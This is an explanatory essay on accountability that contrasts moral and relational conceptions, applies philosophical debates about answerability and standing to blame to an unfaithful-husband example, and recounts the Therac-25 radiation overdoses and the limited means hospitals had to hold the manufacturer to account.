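# Moral and relational accountability: who must answer for a wrong, and to whom

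## Two meanings of accountability

Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct. The word has two meanings, which writers often fail to distinguish. In the moral sense, a person is accountable if they must answer for harm that is their fault. In the relational sense, accountability is a social arrangement in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and bring about consequences.

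Suppose a lorry well within the posted weight limit drives onto a county road bridge, and the bridge collapses, breaking the driver's leg. Investigators find that one beam was too thin because, eleven years earlier, an engineer at the firm that designed the bridge skipped a check she knew she ought to make. Most people would say that the engineer, who has since retired, should answer for this. The county council can summon its head of highways, question him and dismiss him if it dislikes his answers, but he took up the post six weeks before the collapse and did nothing wrong. The council has no such power over a retired employee of a private firm. The driver cannot make her answer either, though he can write to her.

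Real collapses are more complicated. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, gives her own example of a bridge collapse. The public expects an explanation, which might come from any of several parties, including whoever paid for the bridge, the design firm, the contractors, the manufacturers and the inspectors. Even after investigators have traced the collapse to a single beam, they still need to know whether someone cast it badly, specified the wrong size, installed it carelessly or let too much traffic over it. Each of these faults would belong to a different party and be judged by a different standard of good work.

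### The moral and the relational conception

Moral accountability is the obligation to answer for harm one is to blame for. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies information technology, made it the focus of a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, summarizes her idea that accountable people step forward to answer for such harm. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which people are blameworthy if they caused the harm by a faulty act. She feared that computers would bring more and more harm for which nobody stepped forward, sometimes because people could not tell whose fault it was and sometimes because those at fault avoided notice. She named four barriers to accountability that computing had created.

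Accountability is better understood as an obligation to answer for a fault than as the act of stepping forward. The engineer who stays silent about her fault still has that obligation, even if nobody has power over her, and she would honour it by stepping forward. If accountability literally meant stepping forward, her silence would mean she was not accountable, which can't be what anyone wants to say.

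Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, worried that the European Union was making more and more policy without building adequate ways to call the policymakers to account. He also thought the word "accountability" had become too vague, since people used it for almost anything good in government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and "the actor may face consequences". The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be, for example, a minister, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences range from bad publicity to prison.

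This sense is closer to the word's origins in bookkeeping. Bovens, following the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, traces these origins to William I of England, who in 1085 made the landholders of his new kingdom report what they owned. The direction has since reversed, and authorities now owe an account to their citizens. Johnson also applies the definition outside government, to defendants in court, companies facing a boycott and a friend who has given away a secret.

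Bovens's definition doesn't mention harm or fault. The head of highways has to account for his budget every spring, even when nothing has gone wrong, and the council may well congratulate him. Bovens treats transparency, or making information available, as a prerequisite for accountability, but not as enough by itself. If the county puts its inspection reports on a website but no particular person or body may question the people who wrote them, the county is transparent but, by his definition, not yet accountable to anyone.

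The label "relational" can mislead, because many moral philosophers also think accountability holds between people. Cooper and colleagues cite Gary Watson, for whom holding someone responsible requires a social setting in which people demand certain conduct of each other and react badly when they don't get it. The two conceptions differ in the source of the duty to answer, which is the fault on the moral conception and an arrangement on the relational one. The arrangement may be a statute, a contract, a chain of command or an unwritten custom, and it can bind people whether or not they have done wrong.

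### Causation, responsibility and liability

Three neighbouring ideas get mixed up with accountability, and the bridge helps to pull them apart.

The lorry's weight brought the bridge down, so the driver helped to cause the collapse, but nobody would blame him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but whether they are to blame is a separate question. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff (2009) describes a visitor who stumbles into a valuable vase because a child running down the hall knocked into him. Duff says that the visitor is causally responsible for the breakage, at least in part, but not morally responsible for it.

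"Responsibility" is the broadest of these words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted its uses into four, which *Hart on Responsibility* lists as role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. The head of highways has role-responsibility for the county's bridges because looking after them is his job. The driver has causal responsibility because he helped cause the collapse. Liability-responsibility concerns who may have to pay or be punished. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand and control what one is doing, which a sane adult has and a toddler lacks.

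A person can be responsible for something without owing anyone an account of it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) borrows an example from Dubnick in which two strangers on a bus start talking, and later marry, because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them. The third passenger is in a way responsible for the marriage, but no one will call them to account for it.

Writers disagree about whether someone can be accountable for what they are not responsible for. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) treats responsibility for breaking a norm as a prerequisite for being held accountable for it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reads Nissenbaum as holding that responsibility is enough to justify a demand for an answer but is not necessary, as when a person has to answer for what a subordinate,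 a pet or a machine has done. Distinguishing the two meanings of accountability resolves much of this disagreement. Answering for one's own fault requires responsibility, but standing in an arrangement like the one between the council and its head of highways does not. Some disagreement remains, because a woman whose dog has bitten the neighbour seems to owe the neighbour an explanation even if the dog had always been gentle and she had it on a lead, and no official arrangement puts her under that obligation.

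Duff's distinction between being answerable and being to blame helps make sense of the dog owner. Suppose you come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a man tells you that he drove into it. You should not blame him yet, because a boy may have run into the road, or the steering may have failed on a car that he maintained with care. But you may expect an explanation, and you could fairly criticise him if he shrugged and walked off. He is answerable, meaning open to a demand for his reasons, before anyone has settled whether he is to blame. Being answerable creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough answer defeats. If his answer is that he swerved to spare a snail, the presumption stands and you may blame him. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same distinction, saying that to face the demand for reasons is "not (yet) to be blameworthy".

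The reason for drawing the line there is practical. When something has just gone wrong, nobody knows whose fault it was, and we find out by asking people to explain themselves. If only the blameworthy owed an explanation, a driver who hit your car through no fault of his own could properly refuse to give one, and a driver who was at fault could refuse by pretending he wasn't.

Liability is being bound to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, with or without fault. If the design firm's insurer sends the injured driver a cheque and the settlement ends the matter, the firm has met its liability without anyone having explained anything. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. Under strict liability, a victim can recover money without showing that anyone was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour it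 for some harms that involve many contributors, because they think the cost of bad luck should fall on those best placed to prevent it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports another difference between liability and accountability that mattered to Nissenbaum. The search for a liable party ends once someone has been found to pay. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome, so the engineer, and whoever was supposed to check her work, would have just as much to answer for after the insurer paid.

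(Duff uses "liability" more widely than this. In his vocabulary a person can be liable to blame as well as to conviction, and when he says that nobody is liable who is not first answerable, he is talking about blame and punishment. The insurer's payment is no counterexample.)

### What goes wrong when the two run together

The difference between the two meanings of accountability matters in practice, as Lechterman shows with the example of the World Bank. According to a study he cites by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, the Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders call it accountable because it reports to its member governments, while its critics call it unaccountable because of what happens to those people. Both sides could be right about the facts, but neither says which kind of accountability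 it means, and Lechterman argues that the discussion therefore stalls and tempers rise.

He borrows two terms for the split from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron: forensic accountability, which involves establishing who is to blame for a past wrong, and agent accountability, which an agent owes to the principal who gave it a job to do. In *Accountability*, Waldron (2014) likewise finds two main uses of the word in political theory. Forensic accountability is close to the moral conception. Agent accountability is narrower than the relational conception because, as Bovens points out, many forums never delegated anything to the actor. A court did not hire the official who appears before it, and a medical tribunal did not hire the surgeon. The critics' complaint about the Bank can therefore also be restated in Bovens's terms: the people it affects have no forum in which to question it.

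Current writing about AI uses both senses. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adopts Bovens's definition almost unchanged, with an actor, a forum, standards, a process of explanation and consequences. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* uses the word for what happens when a friend tells you off, or sees less of you, because you have behaved badly. A company that harmed nobody in a given year could still meet every part of the LAAF definition, but in the second sense it would have had nothing to be accountable for.

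### The proposal of 2022

Cooper and colleagues propose keeping both conceptions. They start from the relational one and read Bovens as pointing to four questions that must be settled in any accountability arrangement.

The people accountable for a harm may include some who are not directly responsible for it. Some are accountable because they have a lot of money, others because they can explain what happened or because they hold a certain position in the hierarchy, as the head of highways would.

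The familiar harms that someone may have to answer for are bodily injury and property damage, which the law recognises. Cooper and colleagues, writing about machine learning, add some that the law often handles badly, such as manipulation, privacy violations and discrimination by automated systems.

The forum, meaning those to whom someone must answer, may include the people harmed or put at risk and those who speak for them, such as lawyers and advocacy groups. It may also include journalists, elected officials, government agencies and professional societies.

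*Under which circumstances?* Despite its wording, this question is about what the actor has to explain to the forum, and which questions and judgements it has to face. The answer depends on the norms of their relationship. For example, a surgeon owes a disciplinary tribunal something different from what a minister owes a parliament.

Bovens's list is slightly different. He asks to whom the account is due, who should give it, what it is about, and why the actor has to give it. The last question is about the source of the obligation, and he mentions hierarchy, contract and the actor's own choice. Fault would be a natural addition to these sources. Cooper and colleagues have no separate question about the source, but they include fault when they consider who should be on each side of the relationship.

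Bovens's definition is a framework with four blanks, and it doesn't specify how they should be filled. An observer can use it to determine whether an arrangement exists between the council and its head of highways, but not whether the retired engineer ought to be in the room or the driver ought to be among those asking the questions. The moral conception addresses both of these issues. It is equally incomplete by itself, because establishing that the engineer owes an answer does not make her give one. This is why Cooper and colleagues call the two conceptions "solutions to different problems that intersect in constructive ways".

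They locate the intersection in two claims:

- Being blameworthy for harm is "(almost always)" sufficient for being designated an accountable actor.
- Being harmed through blameworthy action is "(almost always)" sufficient for being designated a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations.

A sufficient condition is enough for a result, while a necessary condition is one the result cannot occur without. A high fever is almost always sufficient for keeping a child home from school, but it isn't necessary, because chickenpox is also reason enough. Cooper and colleagues' claims about actors and the forum both give sufficient conditions. Under the first, fault puts a person among those who must answer, but other things can too. Under the second, the victims of a blameworthy act belong among those who may ask, but so may journalists and auditors whom nobody has harmed. The blameless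 head of highways who has to answer to the council is therefore no evidence against Cooper and colleagues, and neither is the councillor who was miles away when the bridge fell. Evidence against them would be a blameworthy person who does not belong among the accountable actors, or a victim of blameworthy action who does not belong in the forum. Because the claims are hedged, there would have to be a fair number of such people, or a kind of case in which they regularly appear.

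The claim about actors makes much better sense if "designated" refers to who ought to be on the list, rather than who is in fact on it. As a description it would be plainly false, since a great many blameworthy people are never called to account, as Nissenbaum complained in 1996. The paper supports the first reading in the sentence leading up to the two claims, which says that those who have contributed to harm by faulty action "are contenders for" the class of accountable actors and that those who have suffered harm, or their representatives, "deserve a place" in the forum. But a contender may not be included in the class, so this sentence makes a weaker claim about the blameworthy than the one that follows it.

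Particular cases are a good test of the proposal because one can apply the moral and relational conceptions separately to each case, then compare who must answer and who may demand the answer. Where the results differ, one can ask whether the arrangement has left out someone who belongs in it or whether fault and harm were the wrong guide to who belongs.

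## An unfaithful husband and who may demand an answer from him

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), the philosopher David Shoemaker invented two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In "Anniversary", Martha drops broader hints each year about the present she would like, but George always misses them and comes home with carnations, her least favorite flowers. Eventually she stops hinting and no longer looks forward to their anniversary. In "Cheating", she finds conclusive evidence that George has been having several affairs. She is furious and swings a golf club at him.

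George seems to have something to answer for in both stories, though no council or court is involved. Martha can question him, judge what he tells her and leave him, so the marriage could be treated as a small arrangement of Bovens's kind, as Johnson does with friends, but that wouldn't explain why George owes her an answer. The philosophers who have argued about George ask what makes it right to blame him, and how much of the explanation already involves other people.

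### Resentment and the demand behind it

The argument goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which is about what he called reactive attitudes, the feelings people have towards those who treat them well or badly. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson concluded that resentment reflects a demand that other people show us some goodwill, or at least no ill will.

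Excuses such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" work by showing that the person did not flout the demand. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", instead lead us to stop making the demand of that person in the ordinary way.

We also make the demand on behalf of other people, and we make it of ourselves. Strawson describes indignation as resentment on behalf of another person, and connects guilt with the demands we make on ourselves for others' sake. So Martha may resent the affairs, her sister may be indignant about them, and George may feel guilty. Strawson thought these attitudes belong together. A man who resented every injury to himself but was never indignant about an injury to anyone else would be "a kind of moral solipsist".

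Gary Watson built on this in 1996 by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An action is attributable to someone when it comes from their values and so shows what they stand for. Accountability depends on the demands that people make of each other. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes attributability as a matter of a person's connection with her action, and accountability as a matter of her possible dealings with her moral community.

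Watson thought that accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes people to bad treatment. A man who grew up in squalid circumstances that made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn to respect other people may do cruel things that are attributable to him, but it may still be unfair to hold him to account as we would anyone else. Neil Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarises Watson's test of accountability as whether sanctions would be fair.

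Watson's "accountability" is a form of moral responsibility that requires only that people live together and expect things of each other, not the kind of arrangement Bovens describes. But Watson also called responsibility "a triadic relationship", in which a person is responsible to others for something. Coleen Macnamara quotes the phrase in *Holding others responsible* and observes that theorists have mostly discussed who is responsible and for what. That focus leaves out the people to whom George is responsible.

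### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker adds a third kind, answerability, and gives each kind its own typical response. When something is attributable to a person, it reflects on their character, and others may call them generous or cowardly for it. When they are answerable for it, others may assess the reasons they thought justified it. When they are accountable for it, others may hold them to account for flouting the demands that define a relationship. For Shoemaker, holding someone to account means sanctioning them, with anything from an angry word to something far more damaging.

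To separate attributability from answerability, he imagines a serial killer's mother who thinks her son is a worthless human being but can't stop caring about him. Her love reveals something deep about her, but he thinks asking her to justify it would be pointless, because it does not rest on reasons.

Shoemaker uses two cases about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In "Anniversary", George has failed to live up to Martha's hopes for the marriage, so she keeps her blame to herself and feels disappointment rather than resentment. In "Cheating", he has violated the marriage's minimal demands, and her blame is open, resentful and aimed at sanctions. Shoemaker infers that Martha holds George responsible in two ways, which correspond to two kinds of responsibility.

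Shoemaker was criticizing T. M. Scanlon, who understands blame through its effect on relationships. For Scanlon, to blame someone is to take what they did as showing something about them that impairs your relationship, and to change your attitude to them accordingly. Martha does roughly this when she gives up on anniversaries, but the description fits what she does with the golf club much less naturally. Shoemaker complains that Scanlon conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability.

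### Smith's reply

Angela Smith (2012) replied in a paper also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her theory grew out of Scanlon's earlier work, though she does not accept all of his later account of blame.

She begins by arguing that people are responsible for something only if it reflects their judgments about what matters, because otherwise it would make no sense to ask them to justify it. "Why are you so short?" might be a request for an explanation, but no one can be expected to justify their height. George's carnations meet this condition even if he has never thought about them, because buying the same unwanted flowers every year reflects how little importance he attaches to his wife's tastes or to the occasion.

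Smith then argues that attributability without answerability isn't responsibility at all. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer wants and does, but most of us don't hold the sufferer responsible for it. If someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, and then learns that Joe has a severe form of the disorder, they take the word back. Smith concludes that we only call people cowards when we think they could be asked to justify themselves. Smith is less confident about the killer's mother. She suspects that the mother's love rests on reasons drawn from her history with her son, since a woman who had given him up at birth and never seen him again would probably not feel it, but Smith admits that she can't prove this.

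She says that George is answerable in both stories because his conduct in both reflects his judgments. The affairs are much more serious than the carnations, so Martha has reason to respond to them much more strongly. How badly George behaved explains that difference, and we don't need a second kind of responsibility to account for it.

Smith changes "Anniversary" so that Martha runs out of patience. She either starts giving George a tiepin every year to see how he likes it, or bursts out, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. If open resentment is the mark of accountability, George has now become accountable, although he still buys the same flowers and only Martha has changed. Smith asks why her reaction should determine what sort of responsibility he bears.

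Martha's reaction shouldn't change the kind of responsibility George bears, but Shoemaker may not need it to. Smith notices that he explains accountability in two ways, sometimes by the sanctions it permits and sometimes by the kind of norm the person has broken. Her altered story counts against only the explanation by sanctions. If accountability depends on the kind of norm, George is merely answerable for the carnations however much Martha complains, and he is accountable for the affairs even if she says nothing.

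Smith could accept that distinction. She already says that what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability where someone has violated a specific moral obligation to others. She and Shoemaker would still disagree about whether a person needs further mental capacities to be accountable, as Shoemaker thinks. George's case can't settle this, because he is an ordinary adult who presumably has all the capacities anyone has proposed. A better test would be someone who has only some of them, and Shoemaker's 2011 article goes on to discuss the psychopath.

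### Answerable in principle

Smith says that a responsible person is open "in principle" to demands for justification. She explains in a footnote that there may not be anyone "in a position to legitimately make such a demand". It is enough that the demand would make sense and that the person could reasonably be expected to defend the reasons they had, whether or not they remember them.

Suppose that Martha dies without discovering the affairs, and that nobody else who knows about them has any business asking. On Smith's view George is exactly as answerable as he was before. Moral answerability can therefore exist without a forum. (It also covers more than moral accountability does, since it extends to beliefs and feelings that never harm anybody.)

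But this seems to leave out Martha. Stephen Darwall holds that being accountable always means being accountable to someone who has the authority to demand an answer. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, R. Jay Wallace (2024) summarises a related view from his earlier work, that morality between people consists of obligations we owe to particular individuals. Someone who violates one of these obligations wrongs a particular person, who has a complaint that no one else has and can press it on her own behalf. George owed his fidelity to Martha. Her sister may be just as angry, but George did not break a promise to her sister.

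Wallace also gives a reason to doubt that holding people to account is the same as sanctioning them. He rejects the traditional idea that anger necessarily includes a desire to hurt its target. Anger is unpleasant to face, which gives the wrongdoer an incentive to deal with what he has done, but at its best it begins a process in which he acknowledges the wrong, apologises and makes amends. Wallace contrasts this with a boss who throws plates at the wall and shouts at his staff over a mess he made himself. The staff can't make amends for a wrong they didn't commit. Martha, however, has a grievance that George could address, and she could hold him to account for it without using the golf club.

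Smith and Wallace mostly answer different questions. Smith explains what must be true of George for the demand to make sense, and Wallace explains whose complaint it is. Even after Martha's death, she would still be the person George had wronged. Darwall is harder to reconcile with the footnote, because he holds that a demand made without authority does not make anyone accountable. In practice, the two views will rarely lead to different conclusions, since Darwall gives authority to members of the moral community generally, and at least one member is nearly always available to make the demand.

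The philosopher Michael Zimmerman imagines a murderer who kills everyone else on earth. If being responsible consisted in being someone whom another person could appropriately blame, she would have escaped responsibility by killing everyone who could blame her, which Zimmerman thinks absurd. He also discusses a castaway who beats his dog on a desert island. Michael McKenna, who devised the example, replies that the castaway still carries in his head the community he grew up in, and that we would have reason to blame him if we met him. Zimmerman doubts that responsibility requires either condition, because we can conceive of a person who somehow developed a moral sense without ever belonging to a community and who would be just as much to blame.

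Those who think responsibility essentially involves other people could claim only that it would be appropriate for a suitable person to blame the murderer if one were there. Zimmerman replies that this makes the thesis trivial, since trees would be essentially personal in the same sense. It is appropriate for people to climb them under certain conditions.

He has another objection, which applies more directly to George. If George owes Martha an answer for the affairs, this is at least partly because he is responsible for them, so his responsibility can't consist in owing the answer.

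Zimmerman seems right that the murderer is to blame even if nobody is left to say so. It is less clear that she must answer for what she did, because an answer has to be given to someone. So even without an institution, moral accountability involves other people in a way that blameworthiness does not. Smith's "in principle" lets us say that the murders call for an answer, but it leaves the murderer with nobody to give it to.

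### Who may ask George

Suppose now that everyone is alive and George's affairs have come out. Martha wants an explanation from him. So do her sister, a stranger who heard the story on a train, and a friend of George's who has been cheating on his own wife.

Philosophers call a person's entitlement to blame a wrongdoer, or to demand an answer from him, standing. Some say that a person without standing has no right to blame, so that blaming is itself a small wrong. Others say that such a person lacks the power to oblige the wrongdoer to respond, so that he may ignore the blame. Philip Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, lists the three conditions for standing that writers discuss most. The matter must be the blamer's business, and the blamer must be neither a hypocrite nor complicit in the wrong. A colleague who lent George his flat for the afternoon would lack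 standing because he was complicit.

Nobody has a better claim than Martha to an answer from her husband. But *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out that those who hold a person answerable must be ready to listen to his answer. By demanding one, Martha commits herself to listening, and she would find that difficult while swinging a golf club.

George did not wrong Martha's sister, though she has a close interest in the matter. Yaure discusses someone who demands an apology for an insult to a mutual friend and gets the reply, "I insulted her, not you." The reply is fair if the person wanted the apology for themselves, but it does not answer a demand that the wrongdoer apologise to the friend. Similarly, the sister needs no grievance of her own to insist that George explain himself to Martha.

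The stranger's position is worse, partly because he knows so little. Yaure imagines a man on his porch who overhears the married couple next door quarrelling about the bins and announces which of them is at fault. When the accused spouse tells him it is none of his business, she may mean that he has no idea how they divide the chores or what happened that morning. The man on the train likewise doesn't know whether George and Martha had agreed to see other people.

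What if he did know? Yaure describes a student who has become an expert on a foreign political party and publicly criticises its leader for treating a member unfairly. The leader's decision won't affect the student or anyone he deals with, but Yaure does not find the criticism obviously inappropriate if it is accurate and proportionate. He thinks cases involving someone's private life may differ because of how the critic learned the facts. George could then object to the stranger's prying, but not to his blame. Other philosophers hold that meddling by itself removes a person's standing, however well informed they are. Thinking badly of George is in any case different from turning up at his house to demand an explanation.

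### The friend who also cheats

George's friend, who has had affairs himself, knows the facts and cares about Martha. He tells George that he has behaved disgracefully, and George says, "Who are you to talk?" Most people would think George has a point, but it is surprisingly hard to say what it is, because the friend's affairs don't make George's any better.

Wallace (2010) argued that hypocritical blame is wrong because it fails to treat people as equals. We all have an interest in not being exposed to moral criticism. The hypocrite protects his own interest but disregards other people's, as if theirs mattered less.

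Kyle Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree that equality is the key, but they think Wallace has explained only why hypocritical blame is objectionable. As Macalester Bell has pointed out, people also blame each other in mean, petty and arrogant ways, and nobody concludes that the arrogant lack standing. So Fritz and Miller need to show how hypocrisy differs from these other faults.

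Their example is a pair of students, Jeff and Kate, who have both cheated in the American law school admission test. Jeff reproaches Kate for it. What makes him a hypocrite, on their account, is that he is disposed to blame others for cheating and not disposed to blame himself, with nothing to justify the difference. They then argue as follows:

1. Someone with this disposition rejects the impartiality of morality, at least where cheating is concerned.
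2. To reject the impartiality of morality is to reject the equality of persons.
3. The equality of persons is what gives each of us the right to blame others.
4. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.

So Jeff has forfeited his right to blame Kate for cheating. If he felt remorse and blamed himself as readily as he blames her, he would not be a hypocrite, and this argument would not apply to him.

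The last step is doubtful, because a man who rejects private property does not thereby lose the right to his bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a different objection from Patrick Todd. If people lose their standing by blaming unequally, then someone who blames one person and lets off another for the same thing should lose it too, even if he has never done anything of the kind himself. Fritz and Miller's own example of unfairness is a mother who scolds one of two equally guilty sons. She is being unfair, but it would be odd if the son she scolded could tell her that she had no standing to do it.

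Todd himself proposes that people have standing to blame only if they are committed to the values that condemn the act. This means endorsing those values and being at least somewhat motivated to live by them. George's friend, who continues to have affairs himself, evidently isn't committed in this way. Todd suspects that this condition on standing has no deeper explanation.

In *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, Justin Snedegar argues that angry blame includes a demand that the wrongdoer show remorse to the person blaming them, and that George refuses this demand when he dismisses his friend's blame. George can't be refusing to feel sorry or to apologise to Martha, because he might be on his way to do so. Showing remorse to someone makes us vulnerable to them, and Snedegar argues that a person can demand it only if their own record on the relevant norm is better than the wrongdoer's.

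These accounts agree that a friend who cheats without qualms may not blame George, but they differ about a friend who has had as many affairs as George, gave in to temptation each time, and now bitterly regrets it. Fritz and Miller would let him blame George because he makes no exception of himself. Snedegar would not, at least until he has behaved well long enough to have a better record. Todd's answer depends on whether the regret shows real commitment to the norm, and Snedegar reports that Todd's later work suggests nobody who violates a norm is truly committed to it. If the friend had only one affair to regret, Snedegar could let him blame George, who has had several, but perhaps not another man who had also had one.

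George could fairly tell even the remorseful friend that he won't grovel to someone who did exactly the same thing, which supports Snedegar's view. Fritz and Miller can reply that this sounds fair only because we partly suspect the friend of being too lenient with himself. Snedegar concedes that intuitions about such cases are not very strong.

Some philosophers doubt that standing is needed to explain any of this. Bell notes that a hypocrite's blame can still teach the wrongdoer something or motivate him to do better. Matt King thinks the hypocrite simply has something more important to attend to, his own faults.

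Yaure still speaks of standing to blame but gives it a smaller role. He thinks that "who are you to talk?" is an indirect way of asking whether the blame is accurate and proportionate. In one of his examples, a couple agree to give up smoking. The woman starts again without remorse, and when the man does the same, she demands a deeply remorseful apology. By calling her a hypocrite, he questions whether he owes her that much, and the two may come to better understand what their agreement still requires. If the blame is accurate and proportionate, Yaure doubts that challenging the blamer's standing can achieve anything more.

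This fits a friend who calls George's affairs unforgivable and his own affairs a bit of fun. It fits less well if the friend gets everything right, because George might agree about what he did and how much it matters and still decline to discuss it with this friend. Snedegar can explain that refusal more easily than Yaure can.

### What a loss of standing leaves untouched

George gains very little by silencing his friend. Fritz and Miller assume that the hypocrite's target is blameworthy, and they don't claim that hypocritical blame is always inappropriate, all things considered. Snedegar adds that George still has all the reasons to feel remorse and apologise that he had before his friend blamed him. The friend may also keep the standing to criticise him more gently. The friend's conduct doesn't affect Martha's standing or her sister's.

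The hardest case is one in which Martha has been having affairs too. Snedegar thinks that a victim who has wronged the wrongdoer in a similar way may not be entitled to demand an apology, although the wrongdoer still owes her one. (The philosopher Luc Bovens, not the Mark Bovens of the definition, argues that no apology is owed in such a case, though it may be sensible to give one.) If Snedegar is right, George can owe Martha an answer that she is not entitled to demand.

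If Martha's own affairs meant that she could not demand an explanation from George, that would count against Cooper and colleagues' claim that the victims of blameworthy action may almost always demand one. George's affairs have harmed Martha, and he is to blame for them. But on Snedegar's account, she loses the standing to demand remorse in anger, and asking for an explanation is milder. She could admit to her own affairs and still ask George why he had his, and he would not be answering her question if he replied, "You did it too."

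## Therac-25 and accountability for blameworthy harm

Unlike George and Martha, who both know who did what, the victims of an accident with a complicated machine may know only that something has hurt them, and dozens of people may have had some part in it. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay on accountability and computers drew on one such case, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine is known to have given six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the computer scientists Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

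### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times stronger, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient could get a hundred times the intended dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

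The first known victim was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who was having follow-up treatment for breast cancer. "You burned me," she told the technician, who replied that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, when a normal dose is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not.

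Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five times during one treatment, each time indicating no dose. The patient had received perhaps 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch sensing the turntable's position had failed, changed the design, and told hospitals that the change made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

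That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL, whose technical support supervisor replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the burn, and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton, and the woman in Marietta had sued. The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later explained that they had not believed the machine could be malfunctioning after such an improvement in safety.

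On 21 March 1986 an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The Therac-25 stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. Its dose reading indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator did not know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

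Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says that he asked whether there had been other overexposures and that AECL's people told him they knew of none. They suggested that an electric shock had injured the patient. An independent engineering firm found no sign that the machine could shock anyone, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, and the beam burned another man on the side of his face. Both men died of their injuries.

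Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they found that the fault depended on typing speed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator changed the type of treatment and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, one part of the program positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to bring up Malfunction 54 at will. When an AECL engineer rang the next day and said he couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him how fast to type. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured the dose at 25,000 rads.

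The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" when it was at zero, so the program skipped the check. According to an AECL manager, changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but it had not yet installed them.

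### What anyone could make AECL do

The hospitals could do little more than ask questions. The Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked AECL to install an independent check on the turntable's position, which a consultant had recommended and the Canadian regulator had requested, but AECL did not do so at the time. In the United States, manufacturers had to report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but hospitals had no duty to report them to anyone until Congress changed the law in 1990. Much therefore depended on the manufacturer's willingness to believe that its machine had hurt someone. As far as Leveson and Turner can tell, nobody reported the Marietta accident to the FDA until after the Tyler accidents.

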